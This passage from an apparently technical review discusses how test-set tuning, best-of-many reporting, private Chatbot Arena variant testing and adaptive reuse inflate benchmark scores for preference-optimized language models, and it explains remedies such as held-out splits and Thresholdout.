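One cause is that the loss depends directly on $\beta$. Suppose training has widened the gap between the preferred and rejected log-ratios to 10. The loss on that pair is about 0.64 with $\beta=0.01$ and about 0.51 with $\beta=0.04$, although the model's behavior is the same. Mahadik and colleagues therefore also compared learning rates at a fixed $\beta$. They also tried a second signal, the share of training pairs that the model ranks correctly, which does not change with rescaling by $\beta$. The table gives each signal's rank correlation with the average of all eleven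 benchmarks, signed so that a positive number means better values of the signal went with higher benchmark averages.

| Qwen3 size | Configurations | Validation loss | Validation loss at fixed $\beta$ | Ranking accuracy at fixed $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 10 | −0.48 | −0.67 | 0.95 |
| 1.7B | 10 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 4B | 18 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 8B | 15 | 0.12 | 0.30 | −0.40 |
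| 14B | 17 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.11 |

These correlations are rough because fixing $\beta$ leaves only a few learning rates to compare, but neither signal was reliable across model sizes. Ranking accuracy worked very well for the two smallest models and failed for the larger ones.

Validation loss did better in an earlier experiment by the same team, in which a search algorithm tried 20 configurations per model size to find the lowest loss. The lowest-loss configurations had an average regret of 0.16 on static benchmarks but 0.39 on chat. At 1.7 billion parameters, the lowest-loss configuration ranked 16th out of 18 on chat. These regrets are not directly comparable with those of the main study because the runs used different SFT checkpoints and wider search ranges. Still, the results suggest that validation loss is a worse guide to chat quality than to performance on static tests.

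The regret figures are probably all slightly too high, because the study uses the same prompts to pick the best configuration and to measure how far the others fall short of it. Some of the winner's lead is therefore luck. Each configuration also had only one training run. But luck with prompts is unlikely to account for most of a 295-point spread, and the case against relying on validation loss is strong.

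Tuning on a judged validation set with its own prompts, instead of on a public benchmark, takes a lot of compute. Evaluation took 29% of the 11,849 GPU-hours that Mahadik and colleagues report, partly because they scored intermediate checkpoints and used two judges. A public benchmark already supplies prompts, baseline responses and judging instructions, and a team has to run it anyway for its results table. Its score is therefore the most convenient guide to tuning.

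### Settings that do not transfer

Teams could avoid much of this search if a setting that worked for one model also worked for others. Mahadik and colleagues compared nine settings they had tried at every model size. On the chat benchmarks, the rankings of the settings for the 0.6B and 1.7B models had a correlation of 0.70, and those for the three larger models had correlations of 0.48 to 0.82 with one another. Every correlation between a small model and a larger one was negative. On all eleven benchmarks, the best of the nine settings for the 1.7B model had a regret of 0.997 on the 4B model, almost the worst possible.

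Changing the preference data could be just as harmful. The team repeated the nine settings with UltraFeedback, a dataset common in preference optimization papers. The best setting for the original data was also best for UltraFeedback at 0.6B, but its regret on UltraFeedback rose to 0.25 at 1.7B, 0.67 at 4B and 1.00 at 8B and 14B. For the two largest models, the best setting for each dataset was the worst for the other. Many of the best settings were at the edge of the tested range, so the true optimum may lie outside it, but these reversals make it risky to borrow a setting without checking it.

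Mahadik and colleagues recommend a small new search for each model and dataset, guided by several chat benchmarks. To save computing time, researchers can train many configurations part of the way and continue with only the most promising. After about 30% of training, the ranking of configurations on all eleven benchmarks correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90, depending on model size. At 4B, the configuration that led at that point also finished first.

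This advice reduces the compute needed for tuning but involves scoring more models on the benchmark prompts. Early and final rankings may also agree partly by chance, because both use the same prompts, and a model that happens to do well on those prompts early in training may still do well on them at the end.

### Tuning to a task and tuning to its prompts

Choosing a configuration for its chat performance is reasonable if the goal is a good chat assistant. Mahadik and colleagues found that the best learning rate for the 4B model was $4\times10^{-7}$ on chat benchmarks and $2\times10^{-6}$, five times higher, on static benchmarks. A developer who ignored the model's intended use would get a worse model. Gains from tuning to the task carry over to fresh prompts of the same kind, so they don't add to the adaptivity gap.

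Researchers can still benefit from tuning and avoid the adaptivity gap if they choose a configuration on one set of prompts and report its score on another. For example, a team could split AlpacaEval 2 at random, choose its configuration on one half and report the win rate on the other. The reported score would then have no adaptivity gap on average, as long as the team did not use the second half to make further choices. The score would be less precise, however. For a 30% win rate, the standard error would rise from 1.6 points on all 805 prompts to about 2.3 on half of them. The split would also not prevent judge exploitation, because the same judge scores both halves.

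Agreement between benchmarks also gives some protection. In the Qwen3 experiments, the average rank correlation between pairs of chat benchmarks ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 across model sizes, while for static benchmarks it ranged from −0.10 to 0.27. Each chat benchmark has its own prompts, so a configuration that does well on all four is unlikely to lead only because of luck on one set. But if a team chooses the configuration with the best average across four benchmarks, that average is still test-tuned when the team reports it.

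Agreement between judges is not evidence against adaptive overfitting. Mahadik and colleagues scored the same responses with a second judge, and the two judges' overall chat rankings had correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 for models with 1.7B parameters or more. (At 0.6B the correlation was −0.27, perhaps because the responses were too similar to tell apart.) This agreement makes it unlikely that one judge's quirks produced the rankings. But both judges scored responses to the same prompts, so a configuration that happened to suit those prompts would have scored well with both.

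### Reuse across papers

If a paper builds on methods that scored well in earlier work, the number of configurations it reports understates the search behind its result, even when every team follows ordinary practice. Suppose ten teams each score 20 configurations on AlpacaEval 2, and an eleventh team adopts the best method and tries five variations. The eleventh team's paper reports five configurations, but its result depends on a selection among 205.

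Meng and colleagues encouraged others to adopt their models and training data so that comparisons would be fairer, and many have. Shared settings make papers easier to compare, but they also mean that successive searches use the same prompts. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) follow much of the SimPO set-up in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* and change how DPO treats pairs on which the reference model favors the rejected response. They searched only four configurations for each baseline they reproduced, combining two learning rates with two values of $\beta$. The reference model for their own method, however, had already been trained with SimPO.

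On the two Llama-3 models, their full method beat standard DPO by an average of 8.9 points across raw and length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates. Without the SimPO-trained reference model, its scores fell by an average of 4.1 points. Most of that drop may reflect the real benefit of a better reference model. But any luck that raised SimPO's AlpacaEval 2 scores could also have raised the new method's, and the DPO baseline did not use the same reference model.

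It is hard to say how much a new paper's results benefit from luck in a setting it borrows. If the baseline and the new method share the setting, some of the luck cancels out in the comparison. Settings also transfer poorly between models and datasets, which suggests that one that was lucky in one study may have no advantage in the next.

Some newer methods try to reduce the need for tuning. In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that SimPO's $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are hard to set because their effects depend on the dataset. In one of their tests, on pairs whose two responses had similar rewards, lowering $\gamma$ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3.2% to 49.5%. Starting from SimPO's loss, they replace both with a single margin, $\xi$, which researchers set before training from the distribution of reward gaps in the training data. Fan, Wu and colleagues recommend the 90th to 95th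 percentile when reward gaps are small and the 97th to 99.9th when they are large. This rule leaves researchers with fewer choices to make using benchmark scores, as long as they do not use those scores to pick the percentile.

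## The bias from reporting the best of many runs

Statisticians call the upward bias in the best of many scores the winner's curse. It arises even if a team chooses all its configurations before seeing any scores. Its size depends on how many configurations the team tries, how imprecise each score is, and how much of the error the configurations share.

### The expected excess of the best score

The calculation is simplest when all $K$ configurations have the same true win rate $p$, so that any difference between their scores is luck. Each score equals $p$ plus an error, whose standard deviation $s$ is the standard error of the score. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors of any two configurations. It is normally positive, because some prompts suit every version of a model and others suit none. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the score of configuration $k$ has the form

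$$
W_k = p + s\sqrt{\rho}\,Z_0 + s\sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_k
$$

where $Z_0, Z_1, \dots, Z_K$ are independent standard normal variables. $Z_0$ stands for luck that all the configurations share. It moves every score by the same amount and averages out to zero, so it neither decides the winner nor biases the result. The winner is the configuration with the largest $Z_k$, and its expected excess over the true win rate is

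$$
\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k W_k\big] - p = s\sqrt{1-\rho}\;\kappa_K, \qquad \kappa_K = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_K)\big]
$$

For a 30% win rate on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, $s$ is about 1.6 points. With 30 configurations, $\kappa_K$ is about 2.04, so the best score is too high by 3.3 points on average if the errors are independent. If $\rho = 0.8$, the factor $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$ reduces the excess to 1.5 points. The table gives the expected excess in points for other cases.

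| Configurations | $\kappa_K$ | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.8 |

The first few extra configurations add the most bias, and going from 30 to 100 adds only 0.3 points at $\rho = 0.8$. Using the smaller published standard errors of 1.3 to 1.4 points would lower every figure by about a sixth.

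The value 0.8 is illustrative, but a team can estimate $\rho$ for its own models from the judge's verdicts on individual prompts. Randomness in the judge or in the sampling of responses lowers $\rho$ because it affects each configuration separately.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, prove a more general result that allows any pattern of correlation between models. For a fixed group of equally good models at the top of a leaderboard, the winner's excess is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test items. Halving the excess on AlpacaEval 2 would therefore take about 3,200 prompts.

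### Unequal search budgets

Suppose a new method and a baseline are equally good, and a team tries 30 configurations of the new method and five of the baseline. At $\rho = 0.8$, on average, the new method's best score is 1.5 points too high and the baseline's is 0.8 points too high, so the new method appears to lead by about 0.6 points. With independent errors, the false lead would be 1.4 points.

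If both methods get 30 tries and have the same $s$ and $\rho$, their excesses are equal on average and cancel. Chance error can still favor either method in any single comparison. The excesses cancel only partly if one method's configurations vary more than the other's. With 30 tries each, a method with $\rho = 0.8$ has an expected edge of about 0.4 points over one with $\rho = 0.9$. A new method with extra hyperparameters may well produce more varied models than its baseline.

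The search grids of Meng and colleagues allow 48 configurations of SimPO and 12 of DPO. If they chose the winners by AlpacaEval 2 score, the larger search gave SimPO an expected advantage of about 0.5 points at $\rho = 0.8$, or 1.0 with independent errors. SimPO led DPO by 2.6 points on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For Pre-DPO, searching 30 configurations against 15 would account for about 0.2 points of a 3-point lead. This effect could determine which of two methods ranks higher when they are less than a point apart, but it explains only a small part of these leads.

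### Real differences, seeds and adaptive search

Configurations are rarely all equally good, and when they differ, part of the winner's lead is real. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of their true win rates, and let $e = s\sqrt{1-\rho}$ be the part of the error that they do not share. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives a split of the winner's lead over the average configuration. In the notation used here, it becomes

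$$
\text{real lead} = \kappa_K\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+e^2}}, \qquad \text{excess} = \kappa_K\,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+e^2}}
$$

With 30 configurations, $\rho = 0.8$ and true win rates that vary by 2 points, the real lead is 3.8 points and the excess is only 0.5. Tuning then improves the true win rate far more than it inflates the reported one, and the 1.5-point excess for equally good configurations is an upper limit.

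Xu and colleagues estimated the winner's excess on AlpacaEval 2's own leaderboard by repeatedly resampling the prompts and ranking the models again. Their estimate was 0.54 points, which lowers the top score from 77.83% to 77.29%. The formula would give about 4 points for 208 equally good models with independent errors, but only three models were close enough to compete for first place. The largest of their 14 estimates, 3.86 points, was for a test of instruction following with 50 tasks and 81 models.

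Selection can bias even a single comparison. Suppose researchers keep a change to their method only if it raises the score, and the change actually lowers performance by one standard error. It will still raise the score about 16% of the time. In those cases, by the same paper's calculation, the measured effect is too high by about 1.5 standard errors, so a harmful change looks like a modest improvement.

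Random seeds add another kind of luck, because two runs with the same settings but different seeds produce models with slightly different true win rates. If a team keeps the best of 30 seeds, the released model may really be better than the other 29. That advantage carries over to fresh prompts, so it is not part of the adaptivity gap. But it disappears when someone else trains a new model with the same method, so the best run's win rate exaggerates how good the method is.

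Suppose true win rates have a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds and $\rho$ is 0.8. The best of 30 seeds would then score about 2.5 points above what a new run would get on new prompts. Re-evaluating the selected run on new prompts would remove about 0.9 points of this gap, and retraining with a new seed would remove the rest.

The formula also assumes that no score influences which configuration the team tries next. A search that builds on its earlier scores can fit a test set much faster.

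### A direct measurement of test-tuning

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the excess by training 36,000 models on five classification datasets. MNIST-1D is a small synthetic task modeled on handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten classes. The other three are language tasks, in which the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC), or whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). The team compared eight architectures on each dataset, using pretrained language models such as BERT for the language tasks.

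The team did 30 paired runs for each architecture. In each run, they made a new split of the data into training, validation and test sets, then trained 30 models, each with a random configuration and its own seed. They selected the best model by validation accuracy and the best by test accuracy, and compared the test accuracies of the two. The validation and test sets were the same size and came from the same pool, so the two selected models are equally good on average. The average difference between their test accuracies is therefore the adaptivity gap.

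The table gives the measured gaps in percentage points. The last column shows the result of the best-of-$K$ formula for 30 equally good configurations with independent errors, using the average accuracy on each dataset.

| Dataset | Test examples | Mean gap | Range across architectures | Formula, $\rho = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.6 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.47 |
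| RTE | 509 | 1.8 | 1.3 to 2.8 | 4.2 |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.3 | 1.0 to 1.6 | 2.7 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 1.8 |

The measured gaps are 26% to 47% of the formula's values for independent errors. For comparison, a correlation of 0.8 between equally good configurations would give 45%. The gap was zero in 48% of runs on CIFAR-10 and 41% on MNIST-1D, nearly always because validation and test accuracy favored the same configuration. If the same proportions held on AlpacaEval 2, the 3.3-point figure would fall to between 0.9 and 1.5 points, but nobody has shown that they hold for preference-trained models.

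Fregonara and colleagues also rescored the CIFAR-10 winners on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 new images that Recht and colleagues had collected. The validation-tuned models averaged 86.16% and the test-tuned models 86.12%, so the gain from test-tuning did not carry over. Choosing the winners by their CIFAR-10.1 scores gave 86.55%, about 0.4 points higher than the validation-tuned models. This gap is more than three times the one on the original images, roughly as the formula predicts for a smaller and harder test set.

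In 35 of the 40 combinations of architecture and dataset, the mean gap was smaller than the run-to-run standard deviation of the validation-tuned accuracy. This comparison is lenient because each run used a different test set, so the standard deviation includes variation that largely cancels when two methods share one test set. Test-tuning also always pushes scores up, so its effect doesn't average out over many experiments as noise does.

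Rankings changed more often when only one model was tuned on the test set. The team test-tuned each model in turn and compared its average accuracy with that of its validation-tuned rivals, and in 18 of 40 cases the model overtook at least one of them. When they test-tuned every model, only 2 of the 40 overtook a rival, and the best model on each dataset stayed the same. Those two had trailed their rivals by only 0.30 and 0.14 points when all the models were validation-tuned.

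These rankings average 30 runs, whereas a typical paper has only one set of results. Within a single run, tuning all eight models on the test set instead of the validation set changed the order of 1.0 to 3.6 of the 28 model pairs on average, depending on the dataset. Ordinary variation between runs was larger, with the validation-tuned rankings from two different runs disagreeing on 2.5 to 7.2 pairs.

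*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found an excess of similar size from tuning prompts instead of training settings. Two search programs proposed prompts for eleven open-weight models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. The team then scored the shortlisted prompts on separate questions. The best prompt's score exceeded the team's reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and the search program.

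Some of that excess is real, because the reference value is close to an average over the whole shortlist and the best prompt may truly be better than average. For a cleaner estimate, they repeatedly chose the best prompt on half of the questions and scored it on the other half. The best score on all the questions was 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than the average of those held-out scores.

### The case for tolerating test-tuning

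Fregonara and colleagues argue that researchers can meaningfully compare test-tuned results with one another if they disclose the practice. Test-tuning is already common. For instance, the official PyTorch example for ImageNet keeps the checkpoint that scores best on the data researchers normally use for reported results. An author who tunes on separate validation data is at a disadvantage against such results, but with open disclosure, that author could also test-tune and make a fair comparison. Fregonara and colleagues do not recommend test-tuning, and their 18 cases confirm that comparing a test-tuned model with a validation-tuned one is unfair.

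Their argument depends on equal tuning, which is often missing in preference optimization, and on random search, in which the configurations are independent of earlier scores. The team warns that manual tuning or Bayesian optimization, which build on earlier results, could produce larger gaps.

The experiments also used no preference benchmarks or LLM judges. Every test item had a fixed label, so tuning could not favor models that exploit a judge. With an LLM judge it could, and some methods might gain more from this than others even if all were tuned equally. The finding that rankings hold when every method is tuned on the test set may therefore not carry over to AlpacaEval 2 or Arena-Hard.

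### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A live leaderboard can have the same bias if developers choose which scores to publish. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, where developers could test several variants of an unreleased model under anonymous names, see the scores privately and publish only the best. Among models tested between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 from Google and none from academic labs. LMArena, which runs the site, has counted more than 300 pre-release tests and about 400 public models.

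Arena scores use a scale on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1200 and found that publishing the best of 20 raised the expected score by about 50 points. (Their summary of findings gives a larger figure, about 100 points from 10 variants.)

They also ran two tests on the site itself. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

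Chance easily explains the difference between the identical copies. The reported intervals are about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. For two equally good models with independent errors of that size, publishing only the higher score adds about 6 points on average. The 38-point difference between the two versions of Aya-Vision-32B is about 2.2 times its standard error, so some of it is probably real.

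The organizers disputed the size of the effect. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants' scores vary. An accompanying technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixes real differences between variants with error from a limited number of votes. The organizers consider helping developers find their best variant to be part of a benchmark's purpose. Their own simulation, which used identical models, found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

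That figure is plausible. Against evenly matched opponents, the best-of-$K$ formula gives a gain of about 14 points for 50 identical models with 3,000 votes each. With 1,000 votes each, the best of 27 identical models would gain about 22 points. A gain of 50 or 100 points would have to come mostly from real differences between variants.

The organizers also argue that new votes soon remove the bias. If the votes from private testing still count, an 11-point excess after 3,000 votes falls to about 5.5 points after 3,000 more. AlpacaEval 2 has no such correction because its 805 prompts never change.

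But collecting fresh votes does not resolve the complaint about fairness. Suppose two developers have equally good families of models, and one tests 27 variants on the Arena while the other submits a single model without testing. The first will usually rank higher, even after unlimited voting, because it has a better chance of finding a variant that Arena voters like. LMArena replies that any developer may submit as many variants as its capacity allows. Singh and colleagues, some of whom work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, suspect that only some developers knew this. In March 2024, the site's original organizers published a policy that describes anonymous testing with private results (LMSYS, 2024). LMArena promised in its reply that a future version of the policy would explicitly allow multiple variants.

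Private tests also give developers prompts to train on. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Much of that gain would probably persist on fresh prompts from the same source, so it is largely separate from the adaptivity gap. LMArena notes that the experiment used an LLM judge on a fixed benchmark, not human votes on the Arena.

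Arena has since added a "preliminary" tag for models that developers tested anonymously before release. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the tag was introduced on September 18, 2025, and stays until enough people have voted on the public version. Arena's April 30, 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, keeps this rule, explicitly allows multiple variants and still provides for sharing pre-release results privately with the developer. Singh and colleagues had asked for a public limit on variants, such as three at a time, and permanent publication of every score. The policy includes neither, so readers may not be able to find out how many variants a published model was chosen from.

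## Why adaptive reuse can spoil a held-out set, and how Thresholdout protects it

The best-of-$K$ formula applies when a team fixes its list of configurations before it sees any scores, but most teams look at a score, change something and test again. Adaptive data analysis is the study of what statistical guarantees are still possible when each analysis depends on the results of earlier ones on the same data.

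Its basic unit is the query, a function that assigns every possible data item a number from 0 to 1. The answer to a query is the function's average over a source, and researchers estimate that average from a sample. For a configuration $c$, the judge's verdict $J(c,x)$ is a query because it assigns every prompt $x$ a number from 0 to 1, and the configuration's win rate is the answer to that query.

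### Where the usual guarantee breaks

For a configuration chosen before anyone sees the prompts, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its score on $n$ prompts misses its true win rate by $\tau$ or more:

$$
\Pr\big(|W_S^J(c) - W_D^J(c)| \ge \tau\big) \le 2e^{-2\tau^2 n}
$$

With $k$ configurations fixed in advance, the chance that at least one score misses by that much is at most $k$ times as large. Setting this total to $\beta$ and solving for $\tau$ gives a margin that holds for all $k$ scores at once:

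$$
\tau = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\beta)}{2n}}
$$

On the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, with $\beta$ at 5%, the margin is 4.8 points for one configuration, 7.2 for 100 and 8.1 for 1,000. It grows slowly with the number of configurations $k$ because the error is of order $\sqrt{\log k/n}$.

Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the configuration is fixed while the prompts vary at random. If a team designs its 101st configuration after studying the scores of the first 100, that configuration depends on the prompts, because different prompts would have produced different scores and could have led to a different design. The inequality therefore no longer applies to it.

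The argument still works if $k$ counts every configuration the team might have ended up with. If the judge records only wins and losses, each score on 805 prompts takes one of 806 values, so 100 scores can form $806^{100}$ different sequences, each of which could lead to a different final configuration. With that number in place of $k$, the margin is about 65 points. For $k$ scores on $n$ prompts, the margin grows as $\sqrt{k \log n/n}$, far faster than before.

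### A high score from random guesses

This larger margin is not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose a test has $n$ yes-or-no questions and reports only the overall accuracy of each submission. A person who knows nothing about the subject can get a high score in three steps:

1. Submit $k$ sets of random answers.
2. Keep the sets that scored above 50% and discard the rest.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept sets gave.

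On average, a kept set beats 50% by $0.4/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1.4 points when $n$ is 805. Its answer to any given question is therefore right about 51.4% of the time. That is a very weak hint, but the attacker has about $k/2$ of them for every question, and a majority vote combines them. The expected accuracy of the final submission is approximately

$$
\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{k}{\pi n}}\right) \approx \frac{1}{2} + 0.23\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}
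$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and the simpler form holds while $k$ is small relative to $n$. On fresh questions the same method of guessing gets 50%, so everything above that is adaptivity gap. The table compares it, for 805 questions, with the gap from simply reporting the best of the $k$ random sets.

| Random sets submitted | Gap from the majority vote | Gap from the best single set |
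|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 points | 2.7 points |
| 30 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 7.9 | 4.4 |
| 300 | 13.5 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 23.5 | 5.7 |

The attack does no better than picking the highest-scoring submission when there are ten submissions, but with 1,000 it produces a gap four times as large, even though only the last submission depends on earlier scores.

*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) confirms that the worst possible bias is of order $\sqrt{k/n}$ when each question has two possible answers. It also proves that this worst-case bias shrinks as the number of possible answers grows. This probably does little to protect win rates, since an attacker who already has two plausible responses to each prompt chooses between only two options.

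A team can carry out a version of the attack by accident. Suppose it tests 20 small changes to a training recipe, one at a time, on AlpacaEval 2. None has any real effect, but each flips the judge's verdict on about 16 of the 805 prompts, some in each direction, so each measured effect has a standard error of about 0.5 points. The team then combines the changes that raised the win rate. If their effects add up, the combined recipe scores about 4 points above the original purely by chance, while the best single change would have scored less than 1 point above it.

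Public benchmarks also reveal more than this theory assumes. A team that uses AlpacaEval 2 runs the judge itself and sees the verdict on every prompt. Suppose two models each win 30% of comparisons, and both win on 10% of the prompts. After running each model once, the team could build a lookup table that returns a winning response wherever either model produced one. The table would score 50% but be useless on new prompts. Any scheme that limits what researchers learn from a test set therefore has to hide the individual verdicts, and in practice the prompts as well.

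### How much data adaptive queries need

The safest way to answer adaptive queries is to collect a new sample for each one, but the amount of data needed then grows in proportion to the number of queries. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) found that reusing a single sample can require less data if the person holding it answers with slightly altered averages instead of exact ones. The table gives the sample size needed to answer $k$ queries to within $\tau$, leaving out constant factors.

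| Queries and answers | Sample size |
|---|---|
| Queries fixed in advance, exact averages | $\log k/\tau^2$ |
| Adaptive queries, exact averages | Proportional to $k$ |
| Adaptive queries, independent noise added to each average | $\sqrt{k}\,(\log k)^{3/2}/\tau^{5/2}$ |
| Adaptive queries, coordinated noise, very slow to compute | $\log k\,\log\lvert\mathcal{X}\rvert/\tau^4$ |
| Queries in $r$ rounds, adaptive only between rounds | $r\log k/\tau^2$ |

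With independent noise, the amount of data needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of queries $k$ rather than linearly, so ten times as much data allows about a hundred times as many queries.

In theory, coordinated noise does much better, because the required sample size grows only with the logarithm of $k$. But its running time is proportional to $|\mathcal{X}|$, the number of different items that could exist, which is enormous for text prompts.

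A faster method that accurately answers as many queries probably does not exist. Hardt and Ullman, and then Steinke and Ullman, proved that under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient algorithm can accurately answer many more than $n^2$ adaptive queries. These results describe how the limit grows with $n$, so they do not imply that 805 prompts are enough to answer $805^2$ (about 648,000) queries safely. The proofs also assume that the queries are chosen by an opponent who already knows the true distribution of the data, which no researcher does.

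### Differential privacy as a limit on overfitting

The noise methods rest on differential privacy, a definition that computer scientists developed to protect people whose records are in a database. A randomized algorithm $A$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one item and any set $O$ of possible outputs,

$$
\Pr[A(S) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(S') \in O] + \delta
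$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 and $\delta$ is zero, replacing one item changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.05, so an observer who sees the result can learn very little about any one person's record.

The same property limits overfitting. Let $A$ be the whole process that starts with the benchmark prompts and ends with a chosen configuration $\hat{c}$. Pick one prompt $x$ from the benchmark and imagine replacing it with another before the process begins. The process never uses $x$, so $x$ is a fresh prompt for the configuration that comes out, and the expected verdict on it is that configuration's true win rate. But under differential privacy the replacement hardly changes the probability of choosing any configuration. The expected verdict on $x$ must therefore have been close to the true win rate in the original process too. Averaging over all the prompts gives

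$$
\mathbb{E}\big[W_S^J(\hat{c}) - W_D^J(\hat{c})\big] \le e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + \delta
$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0$, the average adaptivity gap is at most 5.1 points. Dwork and colleagues prove a stronger version, in which a large gap is also very unlikely in any single case.

Other measures of an algorithm's stability also limit overfitting, but two properties make differential privacy suitable for adaptive work. Anything a person computes from private answers is also private, so the limit holds however researchers use the scores. The privacy losses from successive queries also add up in a known way, even if each query depends on earlier answers.

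The usual way to make an average private is to add random noise. One prompt out of $n$ can change a win rate by at most $1/n$, so noise from a Laplace distribution (symmetric, with a sharp peak) of scale $1/(\varepsilon n)$ is enough. On 805 prompts with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the scale is 2.5 points for a single query. If 100 queries share the same total $\varepsilon$, the scale for each is 248 points. A tighter rule for adding up the privacy loss across queries reduces this to about 93 points, which would still hide any real difference between models.

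### Thresholdout step by step

Preregistration, in which researchers fix their whole analysis in advance, would avoid the problem by forbidding adaptivity. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, considers this too restrictive for most modern data analysis and favors controlling what researchers learn from the held-out data. Hardt describes Thresholdout, a method that Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. It needs less noise because it consults the held-out set fully only when a query appears to have overfitted.

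Thresholdout needs a training set that researchers may use freely, a held-out set that they never see, a threshold $T$, a noise scale $\sigma$ and a budget $B$. It answers queries as follows:

1. Add Laplace noise of scale $2\sigma$ to $T$ to get a noisy threshold.
2. For each query, compute the average on the training set and on the held-out set.
3. Draw new noise of scale $4\sigma$ and add it to the noisy threshold. If the two averages differ by no more than the result, return the training average unchanged.
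4. If they differ by more, return the held-out average plus noise of scale $\sigma$. Then reduce the budget by one and draw a new noisy threshold.
5. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

Suppose $T$ is 4 points and a model scores 62% on the training set. If it scores 60% on the held-out set, Thresholdout will usually return 62%. If it scores 52% on the held-out set, Thresholdout will usually return a number near 52% and reduce the researcher's budget by one unit.

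When the training and held-out scores roughly agree, Thresholdout returns the training score. The researcher learns almost nothing new from this, because a model that has not overfitted should score about the same on both sets. Only a disagreement reveals much about the held-out items. The number of queries can therefore grow exponentially with $n$, the number of held-out items, provided fewer than roughly $n^2$ queries overfit.

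Thresholdout defeats the majority-vote attack in the same way. Random guesses score close to 50% on both sets, so Thresholdout returns the guesses' training scores, and the attacker keeps the guesses that were lucky on the training set. The majority vote of those guesses scores well on the training set but 50% on the held-out set. This difference exceeds the threshold, so the attacker gets an answer of about 50%.

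### A simulation with nothing to learn

Dwork and colleagues tested the method on pure noise. They generated 20,000 items, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label of $+1$ or $-1$, and split them equally between a training set and a held-out set. No classifier can be right more than half the time on new items.

Their simulated analyst used a common method. The analyst first kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign on the training and held-out sets and was at least one standard error from zero on each. The analyst then chose the 500 of these with the strongest correlations on the training set and had them vote on each label. This classifier was over 63% accurate on the training set and the ordinary held-out set, but only 50% accurate on fresh data.

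The figure follows from the arithmetic of the majority vote. The kept attributes' correlations with the held-out labels average about 1.5 standard errors, so a majority vote of 500 such attributes on 10,000 items has an expected accuracy of $\Phi(1.5\sqrt{500/10{,}000})$, or about 63%. Cross-validation would not have helped, because the analyst would still have used the same items to choose attributes and to test the result.

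The team then repeated the experiment with Thresholdout, using a threshold of 4 points and noise of 1 point. The analyst's classifier no longer overfitted to the held-out set, and the reported accuracy was at most about 4 points too high. In another experiment, 20 of the attributes had a weak real connection to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier, so the protection did not prevent real discoveries. These settings use much less noise than the proof requires, so the guarantee does not cover them, and the evidence that they work comes from one simulated analyst.

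### Hidden prompts for an alignment benchmark

A preference benchmark could use Thresholdout if it had two sets of prompts from the same source. The public set would serve as the training set, and teams could tune on it freely. The organizers would keep the other set hidden on a server, generate each submitted model's responses to it, and score them with the same judge used for the public set. A team would receive its public win rate if the public and hidden win rates roughly agreed, and otherwise the hidden win rate with noise added.

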